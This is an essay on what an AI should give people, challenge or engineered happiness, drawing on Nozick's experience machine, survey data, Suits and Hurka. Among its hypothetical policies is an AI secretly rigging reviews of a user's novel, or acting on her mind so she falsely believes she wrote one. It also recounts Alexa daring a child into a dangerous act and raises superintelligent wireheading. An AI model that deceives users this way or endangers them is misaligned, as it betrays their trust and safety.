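# Challenge or Happiness: What Should an AI Do for People?

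## The question and its background

As artificial intelligence (AI) becomes able to do more of what people want done, it could make their lives easy and pleasant, or it could leave them hard things to do and a real chance of failing. How to weigh ease against challenge is an old question in ethics, about what makes a life go well, and a newer one in AI design.

Take one case. A woman wants to have written a novel, and she has an AI capable enough to serve her in any of four ways:

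- Policy A: the AI writes the novel to her taste and hands her the finished book.
- Policy B: the AI gives her the contentment of having written a novel, by acting on her brain or planting a memory. No book exists.
- Policy C: she writes the novel herself, and the AI secretly arranges good reviews.
- Policy D: the AI coaches her, judges each draft honestly, and lets the book fail if it is going to fail.

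Each policy responds to part of her wish. In wishing "to have written a novel", she might want the book to exist, the satisfaction afterwards, the praise, or the years of writing it. She has probably never distinguished between these, because until now they mostly came together.

Happiness is how good a life feels to the person living it, including pleasure and contentment. Well-being is what makes a life go well for that person, and philosophers dispute whether it consists only of happiness. They sometimes call a miserable life "happy" because it had other good things in it, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* warns that this usage is uncommon and confusing. A challenge is a task that takes real effort or skill and that the person may fail. Policy D gives the woman a challenge. Policy B gives her engineered happiness, which is produced by acting directly on her mind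 or beliefs and not through anything she does. Policy C gives her a rigged challenge, a task that looks open to failure but whose outcome or verdict another agent has fixed in advance. C is a mixed case because the writing is as hard as ever and she might still give up halfway, but she cannot finish the book and see it panned.

### What makes a life go well

Which policy is best for her depends on what well-being consists of. In 1984 the British philosopher Derek Parfit sorted the answers into hedonistic theories, desire theories and objective list theories. His classification became standard, although *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues against it and proposes a broader one. Perfectionism usually counts as an objective list theory, but it bears so directly on challenge that it needs its own paragraph.

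Hedonists hold that only pleasure and the absence of pain make a life go well. In Jeremy Bentham's version, the simplest, a pleasure counts for more the longer it lasts and the more intense it is, and its source is irrelevant. That points to B, because the AI can make the contentment as strong and as lasting as it likes, without the frustrations of writing. C carries less risk of disappointment than D. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tests Bentham's view by imagining a soul waiting to be born, which can have either eighty years of very fulfilling human life or the faintly pleasant life of a barely sentient oyster for as long as it likes. On Bentham's view, a long enough oyster life would be better, but many people say that no length would be enough. John Stuart Mill answered that some pleasures are better in kind, so the novelist's pleasures can outrank the oyster's however long the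 oyster lives. This doesn't favor D over B, though, because B could supply the novelist's pleasures too.

Hedonists have a practical argument for D. People who aim directly at pleasure tend to miss it, since nobody can get lost in a book or a game while checking how much fun it is. Philosophers call this the paradox of hedonism. A hedonist who couldn't offer B might well tell the woman to forget about happiness and write. But that advice assumes that pleasure has to come through activity, which isn't true if B is available.

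On a desire theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that she actually gets what she wants, whether or not she feels satisfied. B therefore fails, unless the feeling was all she wanted. A produces a novel, but not one that she has written. C and D both let her write it, so the choice between them depends on what else she wants. If she also wants readers to admire the book, C leaves that desire unfulfilled, though she will never find out, while D at least leaves open the possibility that they will admire it.

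The problem with desire theories is that desires can be manufactured. Parfit imagined a drug, free and always available, that gives no pleasure but creates a fierce craving for itself every morning. If well-being is simply the sum of satisfied desires, each dose makes the addict's life better. An AI could similarly give the woman a daily wish for something it finds easy to supply. Desire theorists respond by giving priority to desires about the shape of one's whole life, or by counting only what a person would want if she knew all the facts. But even a fully informed person can want odd things. John Rawls's example was a brilliant Harvard mathematician who, with every option before her, wants above all to count the blades of grass on the university's lawns. A more basic objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Aristotle, is that wanting something doesn't make it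 worth doing. The encyclopedia gives the example of writing a great novel, which people want to do because they already think it worthwhile.

Objective list theorists start from that thought and hold that several things are good for a person whether or not she enjoys or wants them. The AI Safety Book's textbook chapter *Happiness* lists happiness, achievement, friendship, aesthetic experience and knowledge, and adds autonomy as a plausible candidate. Achievement, something difficult brought about through one's own competent effort, favours D if the book succeeds. C may give her the same achievement in the writing, but she lacks knowledge because she is wrong about how readers received her work. A provides aesthetic experience if the book is good. D therefore tends to win, but a list that gives happiness enough weight could reverse the order if the failure would crush her.

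The usual objection to such lists is that it is élitist to tell people what is good for them. Some theorists partly accept this objection and count a listed good only when the person also enjoys or wants it. Others point out that a theory of well-being does not by itself give anyone the right to interfere. Someone can think D is the best policy for the woman and still think the AI should write her the book if she asks for A.

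Perfectionism is the view that a life goes well through the exercise of central human capacities such as reason and will. It descends from Aristotle's argument that the good of a thing lies in doing its characteristic activity well, which for human beings means reasoning. This theory is the most favourable to D, because she exercises these capacities even if the book fails. Under A and B she exercises them hardly at all. C is harder to judge, because she uses the same capacities while writing as she would under D, but whatever she decides afterwards, such as whether to start a second novel in the same style, she decides on false information.

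### Three scales

The stakes in the novel case are low when we consider a single request. The woman asks an assistant for a chapter and gets one, and if she regrets it, she can ask for criticism tomorrow instead. Even in a single request, a challenge isn't always good for the person. The AI Safety Book recounts how a ten-year-old girl asked Amazon's voice assistant Alexa for a challenge, and Alexa told her to push a charger halfway into a socket and touch a coin to the exposed prongs. Alexa had apparently found the dare on the internet.

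Years of reliance are different, because no single request determines the outcome. After relying on an AI for two hundred chapters, she may be unable to write one herself. Orwell described this process in *The Road to Wigan Pier* (1937). An insurance clerk wants to do something creative in the evenings, so he builds a table, but the boards come ready planed, the legs come ready turned, and the tools require hardly any skill. Orwell thought that if this went far enough, there would be "no possibility of mistake, hence no room for skill". Nobody in the story chose that result, although each improvement in the tools was a reasonable thing to want.

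The question also arises at the scale of a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, which arranges the world they live in. To aim such a system at human happiness, its designers might give it what the AI Safety Book calls a wellbeing function, a rule that assigns every available action a number for its effect on people. That function would have to add up effects over every moment of billions of lives. The psychologist Paul Bloom estimates that if the felt present lasts about three seconds, a seventy-year life holds around half a billion waking moments. The most straightforward way to raise the total is to raise the pleasure of each moment directly. This is called wireheading, after early proposals to run an electrode into the brain's pleasure centres, and it is policy B applied to everyone.

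Researchers have built small versions of such functions by training models on human ratings of how pleasant short written scenarios are. In a trolley problem, one of these models gave a score of −4.6 to pulling the lever, so that the train hits one person instead of three, and −7.9 to leaving it alone. A function learned from ratings of pleasantness would presumably give a failed novel a low score and have no way to record that the woman wrote it. If a single assistant made this mistake, she could switch to another. But a superintelligence would determine which difficulties exist at all, so a mistaken theory of well-being would shape everyone's circumstances.

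### How the question arose

The modern form of the question dates from December 1943, when George Orwell, writing as John Freeman in the left-wing weekly *Tribune*, asked why the perfect societies of literature are so unappetising (Freeman, 1943). He granted that everyone wants to abolish war, dirt, disease and overwork, as H. G. Wells's utopias do. "But is there anyone who actually wants to live in a Wellsian Utopia?" he asked. He found Swift's noble horses, the Houyhnhnms, dreary and thought the Christian heaven would attract nobody. Dickens's Cratchits, by contrast, struck him as convincingly happy at Christmas dinner, because for once they have enough to eat. Orwell compared the makers of utopias to a man with toothache who thinks that happiness consists in not having toothache.

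Orwell's complaint is weak evidence about how people should live, because he surveyed what writers had managed to put on the page, and a contented life may be dull to read about but good to live. The American AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky repeats the complaint in *Serious Stories*, notes that writing manuals insist on conflict, and quotes the novelist Orson Scott Card: "Stories are about people's pain." *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, from Cold Takes, uses opinion polls to test more directly whether any utopia has broad appeal. It reports that people who discuss utopias for a living thought the exercise "pretty goofy".

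Orwell's earlier argument about machines does not depend on literature. In the 1937 book, six men are digging a trench for a water pipe when a machine frees them from the work. They take up carpentry, but another machine has freed them from that too. Most of what people do is work to some and play to others, so a world without work would lose most of its activities. Orwell thought it absurd to suggest that the men could still do carpentry by hand, because he believed nobody ever wants to do a thing in a more cumbersome way than necessary. He was wrong about this, since people do choose to walk up hills that have a road to the top.

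In the 1970s two philosophers treated the question as a problem about value. Nozick described precursors of three of the four policies, two of them in *The Experience Machine* (1974). The experience machine, which gives its user any experience she likes while she floats in a tank, is close to policy B. A "result machine", which produces in the world whatever result its user would have produced, is close to policy A. In 1989 he added an artist whose critics and friends only pretend to admire his work and snicker behind his back. This case matches policy C except that the friends are crueller. Nozick found "their living of our lives for us" the most disturbing thing about the machines.

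In *The Grasshopper*, Bernard Suits (1978) defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles and placed games at the heart of utopia. Where nothing has to be done, people do everything voluntarily and for its own sake, and the main business of life becomes what Orwell had dismissed as putting "silly little difficulties" in one's own way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Philosophy of Sport* list many supporters of this thesis, including Thomas Hurka, and numerous detractors. Suits himself was uneasy about it. Research Outreach's *Envisioning Utopia* (2020), on the work of Deborah Vossen, describes the reader as left to choose between delusion, in which the players persuade themselves that their games are necessary work, and oblivion, in which they find a life of mere play not worth having.

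Yudkowsky brought AI into the question with a series of essays on what he called fun theory, published between December 2008 and January 2009. The reference page *Fun Theory* defines this as the study of "how to design for fun in future society". Yudkowsky was writing for people who hoped to build a superintelligence and would have to give it a goal. On this view, their common mistake is to maximise only one element of human preferences, usually pleasure. People need many things, including learning and challenge, and a future that lacked almost any one of them would probably be unpleasant.

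For some years this was a question about a distant world. It has come back as a question about ordinary software because AI assistants now do much of the skilled work that people used to find hard, including writing, which means Policy A is no longer hypothetical.

### Challenge as a means and as an end

Defenders of policy D tend to conflate the claim that challenge is good because it makes people happier later with the claim that it is good for them even when it does not. The first claim treats challenge as a means, while the second treats it as an end. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) uses the example of wealth, which is valuable only for what it leads to, whereas well-being concerns what is good for someone in itself.

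Orwell held both views without separating them. In the Freeman essay, he argued that the Cratchits enjoy their goose because they are usually hungry, and that happiness has so far been a by-product. Hardship here is a means to happiness. But he also thought effort was part of living, whether or not it made people happy, and wrote that machines would cut people off "from the chance of working—that is, of living".

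If D would make the woman exactly as happy over her lifetime as B, someone who values challenge only as a means to happiness has no reason to prefer either, while someone who values it as an end has a reason to prefer D. If instead the novel fails and she never quite gets over it, D leaves her less happy than B would have. On the means claim, D was then a mistake. On the end claim, the value of the challenge has to be weighed against the happiness she lost.

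The claims also call for different evidence. Psychologists can test whether difficulty and failure make people happier later, for which people, and after how long. Even if they found that it does, the difficulty would become pointless if an AI found a shorter route to the same happiness. The same is true of challenge as a means to anything else, such as the skill to write a second book. No measurement of happiness can establish the end claim, which depends on arguments and on judgements about cases. Its defenders also have to decide how much happiness a challenge is worth. Nozick gives a model of what a sensible answer might look like. He thought most people would rather have a life that gets happier than one that gets less happy, even if the declining life contained slightly more happiness in total, but that they might choose differently if it contained vastly more.

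For the designer of an assistant, the claims have different implications when a user asks for a finished novel and would be miserable as a failed novelist. If challenge matters only because it brings happiness, the assistant should write the book for her. If challenge also matters in itself, the assistant has some reason to offer to coach her, though perhaps not enough.

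## Happiness produced directly

Under policy B, the woman feels the contentment of having written a novel without having written one. Philosophers have debated this kind of engineered happiness mostly through the experience machine, because the thought experiment removes the practical drawbacks and leaves only the question of whether happiness is enough.

### The experience machine

In Nozick's 1974 version of the experience machine, the user floats in a tank while neuropsychologists stimulate her brain so that she thinks and feels she is writing a great novel or making a friend. She picks two years of experiences at a time from a library that companies have compiled from other people's lives, and comes out for a few minutes or hours between picks. While she is in the tank, she doesn't know she is there. Other people can plug in too, so nobody needs her to stay outside.

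In 1989 Nozick revised his experience machine thought experiment. He made the commitment lifelong, put friendly beings from another galaxy in charge of the machines, and added a random device for users who want some uncertainty. He also narrowed the question to whether the machine would give someone the best possible life, or one tied for best, as it must if only experience counts. Someone facing a life of torture might sensibly plug in even if the answer is no.

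Nozick gave three reasons for refusing to enter the experience machine. People want to do things, not just experience doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, but someone who has spent years in the machine's tank is neither brave nor cowardly, kind nor unkind. And the machine confines them to a world no deeper than people can construct. To check that the wish to be a certain sort of person didn't explain everything, he imagined a transformation machine that makes its users brave, kind or whatever else they would like to be. He thought that surely nobody would use it and then climb into the tank.

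Written out in steps, the argument against hedonism runs:

1. A person on the machine would be happier than she could be anywhere else.
2. If hedonism is true, the happiest life open to her is the best life for her, so she would be better off on the machine.
3. Most people who understand the offer would refuse it.
4. They would refuse because they judge that life on the machine would be worse for them.
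5. When so many people share a judgement about what is good for a person, the judgement is probably right.
6. So hedonism is probably false.

By Weijers's count, at least 28 scholars have treated the experience machine as a successful refutation of hedonism. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that nothing becomes valuable just because most people value it. It recommends reading the argument as an inference to the best explanation. The conclusion is then only probable, and a better explanation of why people refuse the machine would defeat the argument.

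Few critics attack the first two premises. Some philosophers doubt that the user would survive the memory loss the machine requires, in which case she isn't the one who ends up happy. Nozick invited this worry by calling plugging in "a kind of suicide", although his case only makes sense if she does survive. Against premise 2, Wendy Donner held that pleasures with a real source are better in kind than the machine's pleasures, even when they feel the same. *In Defense of Happiness* (Silverstein 2000) supports hedonism but rejects this way of defending it, because if facts outside the mind make a pleasure better, then how life feels is no longer all that counts.

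### A pill for the joy of discovery

The machine takes away so much at once that a refusal is hard to interpret. Yudkowsky recounts a smaller case in *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*. The futurist Greg Stock had argued in a talk that pills would soon simulate the joy of scientific discovery. Yudkowsky told him afterwards that such pills were probably possible but that he wouldn't take them. Stock answered that real science couldn't compete because the pills would be so much more fun. "I agree that's possible, so I'll make sure never to take them," said Yudkowsky. They agreed about what the pills would do and how good they would feel, so they can only have disagreed about whether the feeling was the point of doing science.

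Someone who takes the pill keeps her friends, her body and nearly all her true beliefs. She can take it on Saturday and be back in the laboratory on Monday. Only the discovery is missing, so if she still refuses, her reason isn't the tank or having to leave everyone behind. The pill therefore tests whether the joy of an achievement is worth having without the achievement, which the machine cannot test on its own.

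It matters what the pill supplies. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay doubted that a glow alone would be enough, because "your mental tongue would probe for your accomplishment and find nothing". To give the full joy of discovery, the pill might have to make the user believe she has discovered something. A user who knows what she has taken gets a good mood, but if she believes the discovery is real, she gets policy B.

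Yudkowsky thinks full value requires both a genuine discovery and a person who takes joy in it. He sees no value in a discovery that nobody enjoys, or in a screensaver producing beautiful pictures in a closed room where no one will ever see them. A hedonist can therefore find some happiness in everything Yudkowsky values, but finding it proves little, because people can want a discovery both for itself and for the joy it brings. Similarly, if Yudkowsky takes ibuprofen while writing a blog post, he wants to be rid of the headache for its own sake and also to finish the post. To show that only happiness counts, a hedonist would have to show that people want discoveries only for the joy.

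As evidence, though, this is one man's refusal, and Stock would presumably have taken the pill.

### Why people refuse

Nozick relied on his readers' reactions. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, surveyed four classes of first-year marketing and philosophy students. Of the 79 who read Nozick's 1974 case, 66 preferred reality, which supports premise 3.

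Premise 4 is weaker, given the reasons the students wrote down. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of those who refused had rejected something the case stipulates, such as that the machine would not break down. A further tenth had embellished the case by finding the machine scary or unnatural, though the encyclopedia casts doubt on whether this is a mistake, since artificiality was one of Nozick's own objections. Some students cited responsibilities to other people, which Nozick had tried to rule out. Discarding the third and the tenth leaves roughly 37 refusals against 13 acceptances, still almost three to one. Philosophers did no better than laypeople when Guido Löhr compared them in 2018: 46 per cent of the philosophers who chose reality made mistakes of this sort, against 39 per cent of the laypeople.

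The remaining refusals might reflect status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. Readers of Nozick's case assume they are starting from reality. In 2010 Felipe De Brigard reversed this by asking 72 American undergraduates to imagine that they had been living on a machine all along, and whether they wanted to leave. He told some that they would wake up in a maximum-security prison, others that they would wake up as millionaire artists in Monaco, and the rest nothing about their real lives.

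Weijers tried to remove the status quo altogether. He invented a stranger called Boris, who has spent half his life on a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches. Nearly all of Boris's best experiences took place on the machine. Respondents had to say what Boris should do for his own sake. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) kept Boris but made his two possible futures equally happy, and put the case to 81 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. In *Nozick's experience machine*, Hindriks and Douven (2018) replaced the tank with a pill that gives pleasant experiences.

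| Survey | Choice | Share choosing the machine or pill |
|---|---|---|
| Weijers | Plug in oneself (Nozick's 1974 case) | 16% (13 of 79) |
| Weijers, 2011 round | A stranger plugs in | 48% (45 of 93) |
| Weijers, 2011 round | Boris, after half a life on the machine | 60% (75 of 124) |
| Weijers, 2012 round | Boris, slightly reworded | 55% |
| De Brigard | Stay on the machine or wake up in prison | 87% (21 of 24) |
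| De Brigard | Stay, or wake up in an undescribed life | 46% |
| De Brigard | Stay, or wake up rich in Monaco | 50% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Plug into the machine | 29% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Take the experience pill | 53% |
| Rowland | Boris, with equal happiness either way | 10% (8 of 81) |

De Brigard concluded that people want to keep the life they have, whether it is real or virtual. He makes the case again in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), where he adds aversion to risk as a possible cause. But in his reversed cases the machine is the status quo, so, as Rowland objects, status quo bias now favours staying in it. Even so, about half of the students who weren't facing prison left. Those who stayed may also have had a good reason, since Basil Smith suggested that people stay to keep their relationships, which is rational. Weijers took up this suggestion in a later survey, *Experience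 machine experiments*. When Smith put a similar reversed case to a more varied group in two countries, and stressed that leaving meant starting life afresh, 71 per cent stayed.

Weijers's figures allow a rough estimate of the bias's effect. In 2011, the proportion who chose the machine was 12 percentage points higher when Boris had already spent half his life in it than when a stranger was starting from reality, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The total gap between Boris's case and Nozick's is about 40 points, so most of it must come from something else, such as choosing for another person or reading a more carefully worded case.

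The machine in Boris's case is also more attractive. Respondents read that life on it includes tough situations, striving for goals, and grief, so the majority who picked it for Boris were picking a life that would feel challenging. In 2011 they read that users really made their own decisions, and in 2012 only that it felt as if they did. The share who picked the machine fell slightly, from 60 to 55 per cent, and the change in wording may or may not explain the drop.

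That majority doesn't vindicate hedonism either. Rowland points out that a person can think reality is good for Boris and still think that much more pleasure would outweigh it, so he made the two lives equally happy. Of his 81 respondents, 73 then chose reality. Seven of the other eight had ticked the wrong box or believed that the machine would be safer or more pleasant. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Rowland didn't let respondents call the two lives equally good, which is what a hedonist would say. The objection is fair, but Rowland also asked respondents to explain their answers, and only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference.

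A deeper problem is that Boris loses no happiness by living the real life and might gain something, so even someone 99 per cent sure that hedonism is true should choose it for him. Rowland has shown that nearly everyone gives reality some weight, but that weight could be very small. Weijers's result suggests that it is limited, since about half of his students would trade reality for vastly more enjoyment, at least when choosing for a stranger.

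The pill is the most useful of these cases for judging policy B. Support rose from 29 to 53 per cent when Hindriks and Douven replaced the machine with a pill, and it reached 89 per cent for another pill that improves how well a person functions. The experience pill changes a person's mood and leaves her perception of the world alone. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against comparing it with the machine for that reason, but the same difference makes the pill informative. It is close to Stock's pill, and just over half accepted it, so many people who refuse the machine object to what it takes away and have no objection to happiness produced directly. When Kelly Inglis asked in 2021 about a machine that would give everybody pure pleasure with no simulated world, only 5.3 per cent of respondents thought it a good future.

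### From refusing to being worse off

Even if people refuse for the reason Nozick thought, they could be wrong about what is good for them. Silverstein argues that Nozick switches between two meanings of "matters". Something can matter to a person because she wants it or because it makes her life go better, and her refusal only shows what she wants. To show how much the two can differ, Silverstein imagines that tobacco companies add a chemical to cigarettes that makes nearly everyone crave them for their own sake. Smoking gives these people no pleasure and leads them to neglect everything else, yet they turn down a charity's offer of a cure. The cigarettes resemble Parfit's drug, but Silverstein uses them to argue against the weaker claim that desires are reliable evidence of what makes life go well. His example shows that even a desire nearly everyone has can be misleading evidence.

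Nozick had partly anticipated this objection. In 1989 he said that people want contact with reality because it is important, and denied that their wanting it makes it good. He therefore needs desires only as evidence of what is important. Desires may be reliable evidence even if they mislead when someone has manipulated them, as the tobacco companies did. So Silverstein has to explain why the desire for contact with reality in particular is untrustworthy.

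People who refuse to plug in may be responding to some value other than well-being. Life in the tank may strike them as ugly or unworthy of a human being and still be good for the person living it. Nozick could rule out duties to others as a reason to refuse by letting everyone plug in, but he had no similar way to rule out the tank's ugliness. The philosopher James Griffin insisted that he preferred reality because it would be a better life for him. Silverstein doubts that people can distinguish their own reactions this precisely. Weijers and Rowland asked what was best for Boris himself, which helps, but respondents may not have answered only that question.

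Following Richard Brandt and Peter Railton, Silverstein supposes that the desire arises because people come to want whatever has made them happy before. A student takes up philosophy because she enjoys it, comes to want it for its own sake, and carries on for a while after the enjoyment has gone. In the same way, people repeatedly find that deception ends in suffering, so they come to want the truth. On the machine, deception no longer hurts, but the desire for truth persists. Silverstein also argues that if all desires originate in happiness, the best explanation is that happiness is the only thing good in itself.

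The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that people who refuse the machine plainly don't pursue pleasure alone. This misses the point, because on Silverstein's account past happiness produces desires for other things. The last step of his argument is weak, because the origin of a desire doesn't settle whether its object is worth having. A biologist could take the argument one stage further back and say that natural selection shaped what makes people happy, so happiness leads back to reproduction. It wouldn't follow that having descendants is the only thing good for a person.

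But Silverstein is right to be cautious about the evidence. People formed their attachment to reality in a world where losing touch with it is dangerous, so their reactions to an imagined world where it is safe deserve less trust than usual. The experience machine is still evidence against hedonism, but much weaker evidence than textbooks used to claim.

### What contact with reality involves

If something besides happiness is good for people, it may be more than one thing. The person in Nozick's tank is alone, is mistaken about nearly everything, and achieves nothing. In most of the surveys, respondents had to guess at some of these details, so it is hard to know which of them they minded.

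Nozick also imagined a machine that would make its users less alone by giving everyone the same illusion, with each person receiving a coordinated piece of it. He found this less objectionable, but still objectionable. A woman who marries another user on such a machine has a real marriage, even though their house is unreal, but if her husband is a simulation that feels nothing, she has spent her life with nobody. That can happen outside the machine too. In *High Challenge*, Yudkowsky says that it matters to him whether the person he loves is a human being or a realistic chatbot that feels nothing, even if he never finds out.

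Being mistaken is a matter of degree. A user who knows that she is in a simulation and remembers choosing it isn't deceived at all. De Brigard gives the example of Second Life, an online world in which people find meaning and fulfilment while knowing that it is virtual. Even a user who has forgotten the tank may be right about most of her surroundings, since the bakery she expects to find round the corner is there, in the simulation. It is worse to be wrong about one's life's work than about what the bakery is made of. A historian would lose much more if the machine gave her forged archives and she spent forty years explaining a war that never took place even in the simulated world.

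Whether someone achieves anything is a separate question from whether she is alone or deceived. If the machine supplies every sentence of the novel along with the satisfaction, the woman has written nothing. But if it supplies only a desk and she has to find the sentences herself, she has written a book, and the operators could print it for people outside to read. Similarly, a proof that someone works out in a tank is as valid as one she works out in an office. So preprogramming rules out achievement, but a simulation without it need not. Nozick seems to have partly seen this, because he remarked that a person on the machine would apparently make no choices. By contrast, someone who knowingly takes Stock's pill is neither alone nor deceived, and lacks only the achievement.

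A superintelligence could therefore use simulation and still avoid most of Nozick's objections. If it offered people a shared virtual world, told them it was virtual, and left them to do their own work there, they would have company, true beliefs and achievements. His complaint that such a world is man-made and has nothing deeper to discover would still apply. That would matter a good deal to a physicist who wants to understand nature, but perhaps very little to a novelist.

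### People altered so that they are content

In the cases so far, the person wanted something that engineered happiness failed to give her. An AI could instead remove the desire. Suppose it alters the woman so that she no longer wishes to have written a novel and is perfectly content never to write anything. She still has her friends and believes nothing false, so the complaints about loneliness and deception don't apply to her.

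The British philosopher David Pearce has proposed a moderate form of alteration. He would use biotechnology to raise everyone's hedonic baseline, the level of mood to which a person tends to return after good and bad events, far above its present level while keeping the differences in mood that carry information. As a made-up example, if the woman's moods now range from −10 to 10, a rejected draft might feel like −6 and a good chapter like 5. Adding 20 to every mood would make them feel like 14 and 25. Rejection would still feel worse than success, so she could still tell from it that something is wrong with the draft. Pearce's proposal is compatible with policy D, because the book can fail and she can learn from the failure without being miserable.

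Other people would go further and edit boredom out of themselves. *Utopic Nightmares* argues that boredom was useful while it drove people to discover things. Once new technology stops improving life very much, it argues, people could remove boredom or control when they feel it, much as they already manage their feelings by avoiding people and communities that make them angry. The essay also argues that if designers gave everyone the best possible genes and upbringing, everyone would turn out the same. Its author admits to "a fair level of personal horror" at this, but thinks it might be worse to leave people less happy than they could be.

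One commenter answered that nobody needs to remove boredom, because interesting problems will never run out. Mathematics alone has an endless supply. For example, no single algorithm can compute the busy beaver numbers, so finding more of them will always require new ideas. Some alterations would also keep people busy. A commenter on *High Challenge* mentions Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, who chooses what to enjoy by giving himself one arbitrary passion after another, including collecting butterflies and making table legs on a lathe.

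*Against Against Boredom*, a reply to *Utopic Nightmares*, sets out its objection in a toy model. An agent estimates *V*, the number of future states it can still reach, and receives a reward *R* for each action:

*R* = Δ*V* + *c*

Here Δ*V* is the change in *V* that follows the action, and *c* is a constant. Once no available action increases *V*, the agent can at best keep *V* steady, and its reward is *c*. If *c* is positive, it feels endless bliss, and if *c* is negative, it suffers. The essay suggests that *c* is strongly negative in human beings, who suffer a great deal from boredom. It compares this with simulated annealing, a search method that sometimes accepts a worse position to avoid getting stuck on a low peak. Raising *c* would make the agent feel better about its situation without improving it.

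The model doesn't explain how boredom motivates people, because adding the same constant, *c*, to the reward for every action doesn't change which action has the highest reward. A negative *c* would make a stuck agent miserable without giving it any reason to move. Boredom does make people move, so it must be more like a penalty for staying put. Removing boredom would remove that penalty, and people might then settle for the first tolerable life they found. Pearce's proposal instead adds a constant, so people would feel better by the same amount whatever they did and would still prefer novelty to repetition. This comparison assumes that only differences in mood motivate people. If they also try hard because failure is painful, then someone whose worst day feels like 10 might not bother to revise, and Pearce's proposal would have a greater downside than it appears to.

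A hedonist will also deny that *V* measures well-being, since a person can have many futures open to her and be wretched. The essay argues more cautiously that people shouldn't remove boredom until they know why they have it. *Utopic Nightmares* accepts this, but replies that further growth may one day bring too little to be worth the happiness people give up for it.

Yudkowsky's answer in *High Challenge* is more personal. He doesn't want to become more passive, and writes, "A happy blob is not what, being human, I wish to become." Natural selection built human minds to solve problems, but he doesn't base his argument on this because he thinks "human nature" by itself justifies nothing. He doesn't oppose all editing of boredom. In *In Praise of Boredom*, he says that people shouldn't get bored with the most basic things, such as breathing, or the highest, such as caring about other minds,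 and should look for novelty in between.

Yudkowsky's preference not to be changed is a good reason for an AI to leave him as he is, but not a reason to refuse someone who wants the change. It also gives little guidance about who is right, because the change would alter that preference. One commenter on his essay observed that people who had become pure pleasure, even briefly, wouldn't want it to stop. Another replied that people with a slab of jelly in place of a brain wouldn't object either. So people's contentment afterwards is poor evidence that the change was good for them, and if Silverstein is right about where desires come from, their reluctance beforehand isn't very good evidence that it would be bad for them.

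The appeal to what a person wants fails completely if designers make people content from birth, as *Utopic Nightmares* imagines. These people never wanted to be active, so nobody has overridden their wishes. Anyone who thinks these people are missing something has to say that activity or achievement is good for them whether they want it or not, as objective list theorists and perfectionists do.

Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* treats safe, permanent bliss as the worst case in a world where people can have whatever they like, and reports that Bostrom urges readers not to reject it by reflex. If bliss will always be available, there is a case for trying other things first, because someone who is content with everything has no motive to ask for her boredom back. The drawback of waiting is whatever unhappiness people feel in the meantime. For a person with severe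 depression, that may be too much to bear, and raising her mood to the ordinary human level would leave her just as able to change her mind.

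## Why difficulty and possible failure might matter in themselves

Objective list theorists can put achievement on their list, but that doesn't explain what is good about it. They need to explain this because people usually avoid difficulty when they can. Most people use calculators and hire removal vans without thinking their lives are worse for it. Philosophers who defend difficulty often start from games. The goal of a game is usually worthless, so if playing well is good in itself, its value must come from the playing.

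### Games and the value of difficulty

Suits defines playing a game, in short, as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. This definition sums up three conditions. The player aims at something she could describe without mentioning the game, such as a ball being in a hole. The rules forbid the easiest ways to achieve this, so a golfer may not carry the ball to the hole and drop it in. And the player accepts the rules willingly, because they make the game possible, so a farmer who harvests by hand because he can't afford the machine he wants isn't playing a game.

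*Games and the Good* (2006) is a debate between Hurka and Tasioulas about what makes games worth playing. Hurka argued that the rules of a good game make a trivial goal hard to reach, and that difficult activities are good as such. In his view, excellence at golf is good even though nobody needs the ball to be in the hole. He didn't go as far as Suits, who thought playing games was the supreme good.

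Hurka gives two reasons for thinking that difficulty is good. One comes from how people judge achievements. Building a successful business is a greater achievement than making a single sale, and for most people, tying their shoelaces isn't an achievement at all. These cases differ mainly in difficulty. The other reason comes from the experience machine, whose user lacks both knowledge and achievement. Someone with knowledge has a mind that matches the world, while someone who achieves a goal has made the world match her mind. Hurka thinks that if knowledge is good in itself, achievement should be too.

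He adds a simple model, which he calls artificial but illustrative. Suppose someone reaches seven unconnected goals, each worth one unit, for a total of seven. Now suppose that four of the goals are means to two larger ones, and those two are means to a single goal at the top. Each goal is still worth one unit, plus one more for every other goal the person achieved as a means to it. The four lowest goals are worth one each, the two in the middle are worth three each, and the top goal is worth seven:

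(4 × 1) + (2 × 3) + (1 × 7) = 17

The woman who writes her own novel might research four topics, use them to build a plot and a setting, and combine these in the book. That would be worth 17 units. If she asks the AI for a finished novel, she reaches two goals, making the request and getting the book, which are worth three units in total.

A goal counts in the model only if the person achieves it. If bad luck stops the woman from finishing her novel, she loses the seven units at the top and keeps the other ten. Hurka accepts that her activity is then worth less in itself than that of someone who did the same things and succeeded. But an ambitious project that fails at the last step can still be worth more than a string of unrelated successes, since those total only seven units.

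Hurka's model connects value to difficulty because a longer chain of means and ends has more places where something can go wrong and takes more skill to plan. Hurka would give extra credit for variety and precision, and little for repeating the same step. But the total depends on how finely one divides the task. A novel's plot could count as one goal or thirty, and the novel would count as a greater achievement if the publisher demanded six different forms. The model also leaves out physical strength, and Hurka admits he isn't sure why people admire weightlifting but not pie-eating contests. His numbers are best taken as a reason to think that a complex project can be worth more than its separate parts, not as a measure of difficulty.

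Hurka thinks a player who loves the game for its difficulty gains a second good, because loving a good thing for what makes it good is itself good. His example is Pete Rose, a baseball player notorious for how much he would do to win. Near the end of a World Series game in 1975, Rose told an opposing coach that, win or lose, they were in the greatest game ever played. After his team lost, he said much the same.

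Hurka still ranks games below equally difficult work that does some good. He thinks Nelson Mandela deserves more admiration than the chess champion Garry Kasparov, because Mandela's success was valuable apart from its difficulty. For readers who deny that difficulty could make a genocide better in any way, he offers the weaker claim that difficulty adds value only when the aim is good or neutral.

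### Effort and competence

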